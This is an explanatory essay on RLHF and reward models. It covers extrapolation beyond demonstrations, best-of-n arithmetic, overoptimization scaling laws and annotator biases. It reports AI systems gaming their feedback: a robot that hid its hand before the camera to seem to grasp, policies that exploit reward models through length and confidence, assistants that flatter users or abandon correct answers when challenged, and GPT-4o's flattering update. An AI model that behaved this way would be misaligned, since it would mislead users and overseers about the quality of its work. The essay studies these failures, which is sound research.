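Their study helps check how much of RLHF's advantage comes from removing slips. In the final comparisons, they sampled from all their models at a temperature of 0 because this worked better than higher temperatures. The supervised model that won 43% of the time therefore already had the benefit that made the chess models stronger, and a much smaller RLHF policy still beat it.

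On pairs of summaries from the RLHF policies, the reward model matched 62% of annotators' choices. Annotators preferred the summary to which the supervised model assigned a higher probability no more than 50% of the time. Among summaries this good, knowing what people tend to write did not help predict which one they would prefer.

### Going beyond ranked demonstrations

Simulated robots and video games allow a cleaner test of whether a system trained on a learned reward can outperform the examples that reward was learned from, because researchers can measure the true score. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called T-REX, which starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward model that gives higher-ranked demonstrations a higher total reward, using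 the same kind of loss as RLHF, and then trains a policy on that reward.

Suppose three demonstrations show a robot moving forward one, two and three metres, ranked from worst to best. An imitator would learn to move two or three metres. A reward model could learn that further is better, and a policy trained on it might move ten metres. This works only if the quality that separates bad runs from mediocre ones also separates mediocre runs from good ones. If the fastest demonstrations ranked highest but the robot falls over at speeds faster than any demonstrated, the reward model would have no example of this to learn from.

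For their robot experiments, Brown and colleagues saved copies of an agent at different points in its training and used only its worst runs as demonstrations, sometimes as few as nine. They trained the reward model on 5,000 pairs of short extracts from those runs. Across their robot and Atari tasks, the trained policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. In the robot experiments, the ranking came from the true score, so these results are evidence that a reward can extrapolate, but they provide little evidence about how well people rank. The method tolerated a significant amount of noise in the ranking.

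Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a condition that guarantees a policy will beat its demonstrators. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, the condition is:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

- $J(\pi^*)$ is the total true reward of the best possible policy, and $J(\mathcal{D})$ is the demonstrators' average total.
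- $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from the best policy's, by the features that the reward uses.
- $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward in any situation.
- $\gamma$ is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, the best policy would earn 10 and the demonstrators earn 7, so the left-hand side is 3. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, the last term is 2, and the guarantee holds as long as $\epsilon_\Phi$ is below 1. If the reward can be wrong by 0.02, the last term is 4, and there is no guarantee however well the policy is trained. Poor demonstrators are easier to beat because they make the left-hand side larger.

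The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a policy can beat its demonstrators without meeting it. This matters for language models because a reward model for text is probably badly wrong about some strange text, and the formula uses the reward model's largest error even if the policy never writes anything like that text.

The same paper explains why rankings are more informative than demonstrations alone. A reward of zero for everything makes any demonstration look optimal, but a single strict ranking of two demonstrations rules out that reward. Real comparisons are neither random nor always correct, but if they were, each would halve the range of possible reward weights on average, so seven would eliminate about 99% of it.

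The paper's own method, D-REX, works without human rankings. It trains an imitator on the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the imitator's actions, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. That assumption replaces the annotators' judgments used in RLHF. The reward model then learns which features disappear as the noise grows. In tests on simulated robots and Atari games, the resulting policies could significantly outperform the demonstrator. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that this assumption about noise may fail in more complex tasks. It also points out that both T-REX and D-REX train a policy on a fixed reward, which can go wrong when the policy reaches situations the demonstrations never covered.

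### Why learning to judge first can need fewer labels

A reward model adds no information to what is already in the labels and the pretrained model it starts from, and it can lose some. Developers could skip it and train the policy directly on the labels, as DPO does, so it is puzzling that training a reward model first often works better.

Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, consider several explanations and find most support for one that applies when the rule for judging outputs is simpler than the rule for producing them. In that case, a reward model can learn the judging rule from relatively few labels. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best according to some simple reward, which are far fewer than all possible policies.

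The three summary features above show how large the reduction can be. A policy that picks one of eight kinds of summary for each of 1,000 posts has $8^{1000}$ possible patterns of choices. If the same three weights apply to every post, only eight of those patterns can ever be best, ties aside. Three reliable comparisons, one for each feature, are enough to identify the right pattern. A method that treated each post separately would need labels on all 1,000.

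Their experiments on Reddit summaries fit this explanation. Training the policy with a learned judge that scored its new outputs worked better than training it directly on the same labels. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the summaries to two words, which are about as easy to write as to judge.

This theory explains how a modest number of comparisons could teach a policy much more than the same number of examples. It doesn't imply that the policy will be better than the annotators, since a simple rule for judging can still be wrong.

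### When judging is as hard as doing

For some tasks, judging and producing are the same skill. Someone who can tell whether "yes" or "no" is the right answer to a question can also answer it. On such tasks, annotators' ability to judge answers can't take a policy beyond the annotators' own skill, although pooling their labels still might.

Judging other tasks requires doing most of the work of the task itself. An annotator has to read the original post to tell whether a summary leaves out something important. If time is short, annotators may judge by whatever is easy to check. In an earlier summarisation project, described in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), researchers asked annotators only to make sure that summaries were accurate. The annotators preferred sentences copied straight from the original, perhaps because these are easy to verify, and the models learned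 to copy.

The 2017 experiments also include failures of this kind. In the game Q*bert, agents trained on computer-generated labels eventually did almost as well as agents that could see the score. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips were confusing to judge. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Better tools can sometimes make judging easy again, but the researchers had to notice the trick before they could fix it.

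Cryptography is a harder case for the view that judging work is easier than producing it. Nobody has proved that AES, the most widely used encryption standard, is secure. To judge ciphers well, cryptographers spent decades learning which attacks a cipher has to resist, and that probably took far more effort than designing AES once they knew. Those who think judging is generally easier reply that this still holds for each separate step, since recognising a successful attack on a cipher is much easier than inventing one.

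Another objection is that far more outputs look good than are good. Suppose a million possible research proposals would look good to a reviewer but only a thousand of them are good. A system that picks at random from the million will produce a good one 0.1% of the time, and selecting harder for appearance won't help. But the same count applies to proposals that people write, and people do better than 0.1% because they don't pick at random. They are mostly trying to be right, and their mistakes are mostly honest. We therefore can't infer from the count alone how often a policy's impressive outputs will be good. That depends on how the policy finds them, and RLHF does select for what looks good to annotators.

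Whether people can train a system to outdo them also depends on how long they have to judge its work. Fooling someone who looks at a research proposal for a minute is probably easier than writing a good one, but fooling a group of experts who spend a month looking for flaws may well be harder. The annotators in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per comparison, which is long enough to judge a backflip but far too short to judge a research proposal.

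### When people's reactions are the standard

Judging should be easiest when the aim is to produce a certain reaction in people. A speech that changes its audience's minds is persuasive, even if no one in the audience could have written it. People can still be wrong about what persuaded them, but researchers can measure people's behavior instead of asking for their opinion.

AI systems now perform very well by this standard. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Comparing AI with skilled people avoids the problem with the Reddit writers.

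The result doesn't show that a reward model was responsible, because comparing finished systems with people doesn't separate the effects of different stages of training. A language model is trained on many arguments and appeals during pretraining, and it can produce relevant facts faster than a canvasser can. Ordinary preference labels also record the answer people like, which may not be the one that changes their minds. To measure what a reward model contributes, researchers would need to train one on people's measured reactions and compare the same language model with and without it.

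## How selection turns better judging into better output

Suppose a policy writes sixteen summaries of the same Reddit post, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-n. Readers see better summaries even though the policy hasn't changed, and simple arithmetic shows how much better they are.

### The arithmetic of best-of-n

Measure the true quality of the policy's outputs, and their reward scores, in standard deviations from the policy's average. Assume that the two are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve, and that their correlation is $\rho$. For two outputs drawn at random, the gap in quality and the gap in score also have correlation $\rho$. The chance that both gaps point the same way is the reward model's accuracy on pairs:

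$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the number 3.14, not the policy. A judge who is right on 70% of pairs has a correlation of 0.59, and one who is right on 80% has a correlation of 0.81.

An output that scores $s$ standard deviations above average is, on average, $\rho s$ standard deviations above average in quality. The highest of $n$ scores is, on average, $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. The expected gain in true quality is therefore $\rho\, m_n$. For sixteen draws $m_n$ is 1.77, so selecting with the 70% judge raises expected quality by 1.04 standard deviations, and selecting with the 80% judge raises it by 1.43.

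| Accuracy on pairs | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.91 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 1.43 | 1.90 | 2.62 |
| 100% | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 3.24 |

A summary 1.04 standard deviations above average is better than about 85% of what the policy writes, so a judge who is wrong on three pairs in ten can still select summaries well above average. Each extra draw helps less than the one before, however, so it takes many more draws to make up for a less accurate judge. A judge who is right on 70% of pairs needs about 80 draws to match what a judge who is right on 80% gets from 16.

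One annotator with the same accuracy could get about the same gain by reading the sixteen summaries and picking one, so none of this depends on pooling labels. The reward model makes it practical to do this for every request.

The further the policy starts below the annotators' own writing, the more draws it takes to surpass them. If annotators would write summaries one standard deviation better than the policy's average, selecting from sixteen draws with the 70% judge is enough. If the gap were three standard deviations, it would take millions of draws with the same judge.

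Best-of-n can only pick from what the policy writes. A kind of summary that the policy writes once in a thousand attempts will appear in less than 2% of sets of sixteen drafts. The gains in the table also scale with how much the policy's summaries vary in quality, so selection improves little when all sixteen are nearly identical.

The gain from selection depends on the reward model's accuracy on pairs of outputs from this policy, which can be much lower than its accuracy elsewhere. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained one reward model that was right on 76% of pairs from a public dataset but on only 59% of pairs written by the policy it was meant to improve. In the normal model, selecting from sixteen draws gains about 1.3 standard deviations at 76% accuracy but only about 0.5 at 59%.

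### Distance from the starting model

Researchers measure how far selection or training has moved a policy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output of the new policy, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to write it than the starting model was, then average. This is the quantity that the penalty in RLHF charges for. For best-of-n it has a simple upper value, reached when no two outputs tie:

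$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula follows from how best-of-n changes each output's probability. If an output scores higher than a share $u$ of the policy's outputs, best-of-n keeps it only when the other $n-1$ drafts score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ drafts could be that output, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$. The logarithm of this factor is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$. Among the outputs that best-of-n keeps, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so the logarithm of the factor averages $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

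The KL divergence from the starting model, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is 1.8 for best-of-16, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10 for best-of-60,000. If scores follow a bell curve, no method can raise the average score by more than $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$ standard deviations. At 1.8 nats that limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-16 comes close to it with a gain of 1.77.

### What reinforcement learning adds

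Best-of-n needs $n$ drafts for every request. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy so that a single draft tends to score well. The policy that maximises the score minus the penalty is the starting model with every output reweighted by its score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ shifts the whole curve up by $1/\beta$ and moves the policy $1/(2\beta^2)$ nats from the starting model. A weight of 0.5 raises the average score by 2 standard deviations and moves the policy 2 nats. A weight of 0.25 raises the average by 4 standard deviations and moves the policy 8 nats. Best-of-n would need about 20,000 drafts per request to match that gain.

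Training can move a policy far from the supervised model because it works in steps. Each update makes high-scoring outputs more common, and the improved policy then generates the next drafts. A summary that the supervised model would almost never have written can become common if outputs partway toward it also earn higher scores.

The penalty determines how far selection shifts the model's outputs, but it is the same for useful and useless changes if they raise an output's probability by the same factor.

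### Where true quality peaks

In the normal model, a higher score always means higher quality on average, however hard the developer selects. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real reward models depart from this. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers used up to 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the smaller models.

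At first the gold score rose along with the smaller model's score. Then the gold score fell while the smaller model's kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL distance, they found that two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The number $a$ sets how fast quality improves early on, and $b$ sets how fast the improvement diminishes. Each method has its own values. In the normal model, $b$ would be zero and the best-of-n gain would follow nearly a straight line. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 standard deviations when $d$ is 2.5, or about 1,400 drafts per request, and more drafts would make the output worse. If $b$ were 0.1 instead, the gain would peak at 2.5 standard deviations when $d$ is 5.

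The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with at most 1,000 drafts, and it held when they tested it with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where its slope becomes infinite.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton link the coefficients $a$ and $b$ to different failures. The first is luck. If a score is quality plus independent noise, an output with a very high score probably had lucky noise as well as high quality. For a judge who is right on 70% of pairs, only about 35% of the apparent improvement is real. Luck lowers $a$ but can't make quality fall. The second failure occurs when the policy produces text outside the range of the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may reward length without limit, and the policy will keep adding words after they stop helping. The researchers expect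 this second failure to explain most of $b$.

$b$ fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the reward model's size. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same labels four times didn't raise it at all. A larger policy gained less because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and it exploited the reward model no more than a smaller policy did.

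The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, as stopping early would, but it did not raise the gold score at any given distance. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, for methods such as DPO. The formula that describes this pattern in reinforcement learning also fit these methods. A correction for length didn't remove the fall and may have made it worse.

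### Over-optimised summaries

The summarisation study shows the same pattern with people as judges. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, using penalties of different strengths, and asked annotators to compare the policies' summaries with the Reddit writers' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with annotators' preferences.

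One of these policies was 250 nats from the supervised model. For best-of-n to get that far, n would need to have more than a hundred digits. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce text that selecting from the supervised model's drafts never would, which makes it more powerful and easier to overdo. But distances for the two methods aren't directly comparable. In the experiments with the gold reward model, reinforcement learning moved much further from the supervised model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and still reached a higher peak.

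With a weaker judge, selection stops improving the output sooner. Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n with ROUGE, an automatic score for how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked earlier and lower than with their reward models. ROUGE agreed with annotators on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs from the RLHF policies, which is no better than chance.

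### Rare but enormous errors

Extreme values are very rare in a bell curve. If a reward model's errors have a heavier tail, a few outputs get absurdly high scores. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's outputs has a flaw that adds 10,000 points to its score. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand raises the average score by about 10 points, yet its KL divergence from the starting model is less than 0.01 nats. The other 999 outputs are no better than before. With bell-shaped scores, the same divergence would raise the average by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

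Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward with no gain in true quality. These policies stay so close to the original model that the penalty for moving away from it barely affects them. Selecting only outputs above a very high score fails in a similar way, because error accounts for nearly all of the score. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, however, relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit, as long as quality has no upper limit.

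To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models. The scores looked roughly normally distributed on text from a chat model, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have moved the policy about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Neither reward model showed the enormous errors that the theorem requires.

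This is reassuring about one danger but doesn't explain the peaks in the other experiments, where the reward model's errors probably depended on what the policy wrote. If a reward model favours longer answers, for example, its error on each answer is modest but always in the same direction, so optimisation can amplify it. Kwa and colleagues themselves doubt that errors are independent in practice.

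### How far more labels move the peak

The experiments with the gold reward model gave no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a distance of $K$ nats, the gain grows roughly as:

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

More optimisation helps while $K$ is below $\log M$, but the labels can't support any more beyond that point. Ten times as many labels would justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the limit on the gain by about 12%.

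They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its labels, and up to 8,192 drafts per request. Each reward model's best gain followed the formula closely. A plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. The trend also held when random noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. This is compatible with the damage that flipped labels did in AlpacaFarm, because the researchers here measured each reward model at its best number of drafts, not beyond it.

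The proof assumes that a label gives no information about answers outside the pairs that annotators compared. Real reward models use what they learn from one pair to judge others, as in the earlier example of summaries with dates, so the theorem doesn't strictly limit them. The experiments are better evidence because they used new requests, but human labels and actual policy training remain untested.

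### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so no reward model can beat one that ranks every output correctly. In reinforcement learning, the gaps between scores also matter. Each update compares the scores of outputs the policy has just generated, and if those scores are nearly equal, they provide little signal for changing the policy.

Razin and colleagues call the spread of these scores the reward variance. They prove that low variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum training time in their theorem grows tenfold when the variance falls a thousandfold. In a fixed training time, a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore produce a worse system than a less accurate one whose scores vary more.

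In their main experiment, an existing reward model served as the true standard for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. All had the same overall scale:

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
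| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.63 | 66% |
| Trained only on other models' outputs | 0.31 | 59% |
| The true reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| The true reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly with the squeezed reward than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward model improved the policy faster than the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

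After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The negative correlation shouldn't count against accuracy in general, because variance and accuracy rose together among the five learned reward models, and only the true reward and its squeezed version separate the two. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

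Other recent results also find that accuracy predicts best-of-n better than it predicts training:

- *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict performance in best-of-n, but that in RLHF it also matters whether the policy and the reward model descend from the same base model.
- In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model with 7 billion parameters led the policy to raise its scores by writing longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept lengths stable and gave a better policy. A higher score on the original RewardBench didn't always mean a better policy.
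- *R-Align* (2026) compares reward models that explain their verdicts. On one benchmark, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the trained policies' performance, whereas a score that also checked the explanations had a correlation of 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, which left little room for them to predict anything.
- *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some ranking errors are harmless or even helpful in training. Weighting errors by their harm usually predicted policy quality better, though the correlation could still be weak.

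Better judging leads less reliably to better writing in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. A reward model that is more accurate than its annotators on a test set may still train a policy badly, because it gives the policy's own drafts scores that are too close together or has a bias that the policy can exploit.

### Fresh labels each round

Developers can correct a reward model by showing annotators what the policy now writes. If the policy has started to pad its answers, annotators who dislike padding will choose the shorter answer, and the next reward model will learn not to favor an answer for its length.

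Meta's Llama 2 team collected labels in weekly batches, using outputs from the latest versions of the chat model, and trained five successive versions with RLHF. They said they did this because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the policy produces new kinds of text. As a check, they compared their reward models with a more general one trained on public data and saw no divergence. They thought the repeated updates might explain this, but they didn't test it by training a version without fresh labels. However, GPT-4 preferred the new models to ChatGPT by a smaller margin than Meta's own reward models did, which is consistent with mild over-optimisation.

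The formula for reinforcement learning gives a rough estimate of what fresh labels could add. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that splitting the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gain by $b\,d\log k$. At the distance where the gain from a single round would peak, two rounds would give a gain 69% larger, and five rounds about 2.6 times as large. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The researchers expect the formula to stop holding when rounds are very short.

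Even under these assumptions, new labels don't change the losses from ordinary luck. Annotators also find it harder to tell an improved policy's answers apart, and new labels can correct only the faults that annotators notice.

### Karpathy's objection

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, thinks RLHF is inferior to real reinforcement learning. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Karpathy calls the reward model a "vibe check" and "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans". He argues that a reward model, unlike a game, doesn't provide an actual win to aim for, so developers can't run RLHF for long before the policy learns to exploit the reward model.

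Experiments support the view that a fixed reward model can guide training only so far. A program that learns a game from its real rules can keep training for as long as it improves, because it is rewarded for winning, which is the actual goal. A summarisation policy has no such signal, and its reward model becomes misleading once training has moved the policy far enough from its starting point. Larger reward models and more labels let the policy move further before this happens, but the gains grow slowly.

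His objection implies a limit on how much a policy can gain, but the gain can still be real, since annotators did prefer the optimised summaries before the peak. A policy that starts a little below its annotators may need to improve by only one or two standard deviations to pass them, and a moderately accurate judge can make that possible. A policy that starts far below them needs a reward that stays reliable over a much larger improvement.

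Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. Developers have since widely used rewards based on checks that a program can run, which Liu and colleagues list among the extensions of RLHF. These rewards suit one of his examples, rewriting Java code in Python, because tests can show whether the new program works. They don't help with his other examples, such as telling a joke or summarising an article, where the reward still has to come from somebody's judgement.

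## Errors that annotators share

Even a mild tendency to make the same mistakes limits how much a panel of annotators can gain from averaging. Suppose several annotators score the same summary, their errors all have the same variance, and the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of $c$. The variance of the average over $n$ annotators, as a fraction of one annotator's variance, is:

$$c + \frac{1-c}{n}$$

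Adding annotators shrinks the second term but not the first. At a correlation of 0.2, the average of a hundred annotators has 0.208 times the variance of one annotator, so the hundred reduce variance about as much as five independent annotators would. No panel, however large, can reduce it more than $1/c$ independent annotators would.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 annotators | Worth of 100 annotators | Upper limit |
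|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Goldberg's clinicians shared errors. A typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians raised it only to 0.35. If their errors had been independent, the average would have reached about 0.84. They all worked from the same questionnaire scores, so when a patient's scores were misleading, they probably misled most of the clinicians.

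Annotators can share an error without seeing the same pair. If people in general take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, annotators who label different pairs will tend to favor the more confident response. A reward model fitted to their labels gives confidence a positive weight, as it did with dates in the earlier example.

### When most annotators are wrong

Suppose one chatbot answer recommends antibiotics for a cold and another doesn't, and only 40% of annotators know that antibiotics don't work on colds. By the jury theorem, a majority of 11 annotators then picks the better answer about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it about 2% of the time. As a panel grows, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which most annotators are right, rather than 100%.

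The agreement rate won't necessarily reveal a shared misconception. If 90% of annotators held it, two annotators picked at random would agree 82% of the time, which is higher than the agreement rates in the summarisation study.

### The dispute over random noise

Some optimists about RLHF point out that neural networks can learn from extremely noisy labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Their best network was still about 91% accurate on a correctly labelled test set. On this view, mistakes in human labels should reduce performance somewhat but not cause a disaster.

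The networks succeeded because the correct label was still the most common one. With ten digits, 100 random labels include about ten for each digit, so adding one correct label gives the correct digit about 11 labels and every other digit about ten. A network can detect that small lead if it has enough data. To reach 90% accuracy, the networks needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

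Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. With $K$ possible labels and evenly spread noise, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grows, if the noise rate is below $(K-1)/K$. For a choice between two outputs, that limit is one half, as in the formula for random flips.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, objects that human errors are regular enough to describe briefly and predict. Predicting those errors helps a model predict the labels, so a system that learns faithfully from human feedback will learn the errors too.

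In a second experiment relevant to this objection, Rolnick and colleagues made the wrong labels favour particular digits instead of spreading them evenly. The network did about as well as before while the correct label remained slightly more common than any wrong one, but much worse when the most common wrong label became as common as the correct one. They didn't test what happens when a wrong label is more common than the correct one, but a network trained on sevens mostly labelled as ones will presumably learn to label them as ones. The errors they introduced also depended only on the digit, not the particular image, whereas annotators' mistakes often depend on the particular output, such as how fluently it states something false.

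The optimists are therefore right that a systematic error need not ruin a classifier, as long as it affects a minority of the labels for each kind of input. Yudkowsky's concern applies when most annotators get a recognisable kind of question wrong, as in the earlier example of posts about statistics.

The comparison with classifiers also leaves out that developers optimise a policy against a reward model's scores. A classifier usually reports only the most likely label, so if 20% of the ones in its training data are labelled "seven", it can still answer "one" every time. A reward model's scores also reflect the minority's choices, so a shared bias too weak to change which answer most annotators choose still raises the score of every answer it favours, and policy optimisation can magnify that effect.

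Suppose annotators pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, flattery raises an answer's reward by only 0.24 points. But with the penalty weight of 0.05 from the summarisation study, the best policy multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by $e^{0.24/0.05}$, or about 120. If 10% of the supervised model's answers flattered the user, about 93% of the trained policy's would. This assumes that training reaches the optimum and that flattering answers are otherwise as good as the rest. The penalty does little to prevent this change because people often flatter each other, so the supervised model already gives flattery a fair probability.

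Yudkowsky draws a much stronger conclusion, that a system which perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the people who give them. None of these experiments involves an optimiser nearly that powerful. Optimists add that current language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, that RLHF changes them only moderately, and that developers can find and fix failures before systems become dangerous. But developers often use more human ratings to look for failures, and if annotators overlook an error during training, similar annotators will probably overlook it during testing. To find such errors, developers need a better standard than the training labels.

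### Length and confidence

The bias towards longer outputs also appears outside the summarisation study. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with a reward model trained on users' votes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The policy trained with it learned to write long answers of lower quality.

A bias toward confident writing is more troubling because confidence can hide factual errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. One group of annotators marked errors in each text, a second rated its overall quality, and a third rated how assertive it was. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples of each type of error to estimate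 how many there really were.

The annotators missed some factual errors in every condition, and more in the assertive texts. Combining several people's answers into each verdict did not remove this bias. The researchers' own checks are not a perfect standard, but the researchers took more care than the annotators could.

Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. This alone doesn't prove a bias, since better answers may deserve more confidence. But in a separate experiment, factual errors influenced the quality ratings much less than refusals to answer. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn only a small penalty for factual errors. Llama 2 sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. It was the only model in the comparison that Hosking and colleagues describe as trained with RLHF on a large amount of human preference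 data. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

The annotators also seem to have let their general impression of a text affect their judgement of its facts. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different question, they correctly marked it as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in it, despite instructions to judge the facts separately from the request. Asking about accuracy separately may therefore not be enough to get an independent judgement of it.

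### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a text when users said they liked it. When users challenged a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

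Sharma and colleagues tested whether annotators' choices encouraged this, using 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict the annotators' choices from these features. It was correct on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

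Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer annotators chose. Annotators also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 points. A policy trained on these choices would therefore be rewarded for both truth and agreement, and it could gain reward by agreeing with the user on questions it couldn't answer correctly.

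The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2. Optimising answers against it increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. They then made a second version of the model by adding, before each request, a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. Best-of-n gave more truthful answers with this version than with the original. The original reward model evidently contained some of the knowledge needed to pick truthful answers, but its scores didn't give that knowledge enough weight.

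OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to the company, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users in a small trial had liked the new model, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it does show that collecting ratings from a very large number of users doesn't cancel out a taste that many of them share.

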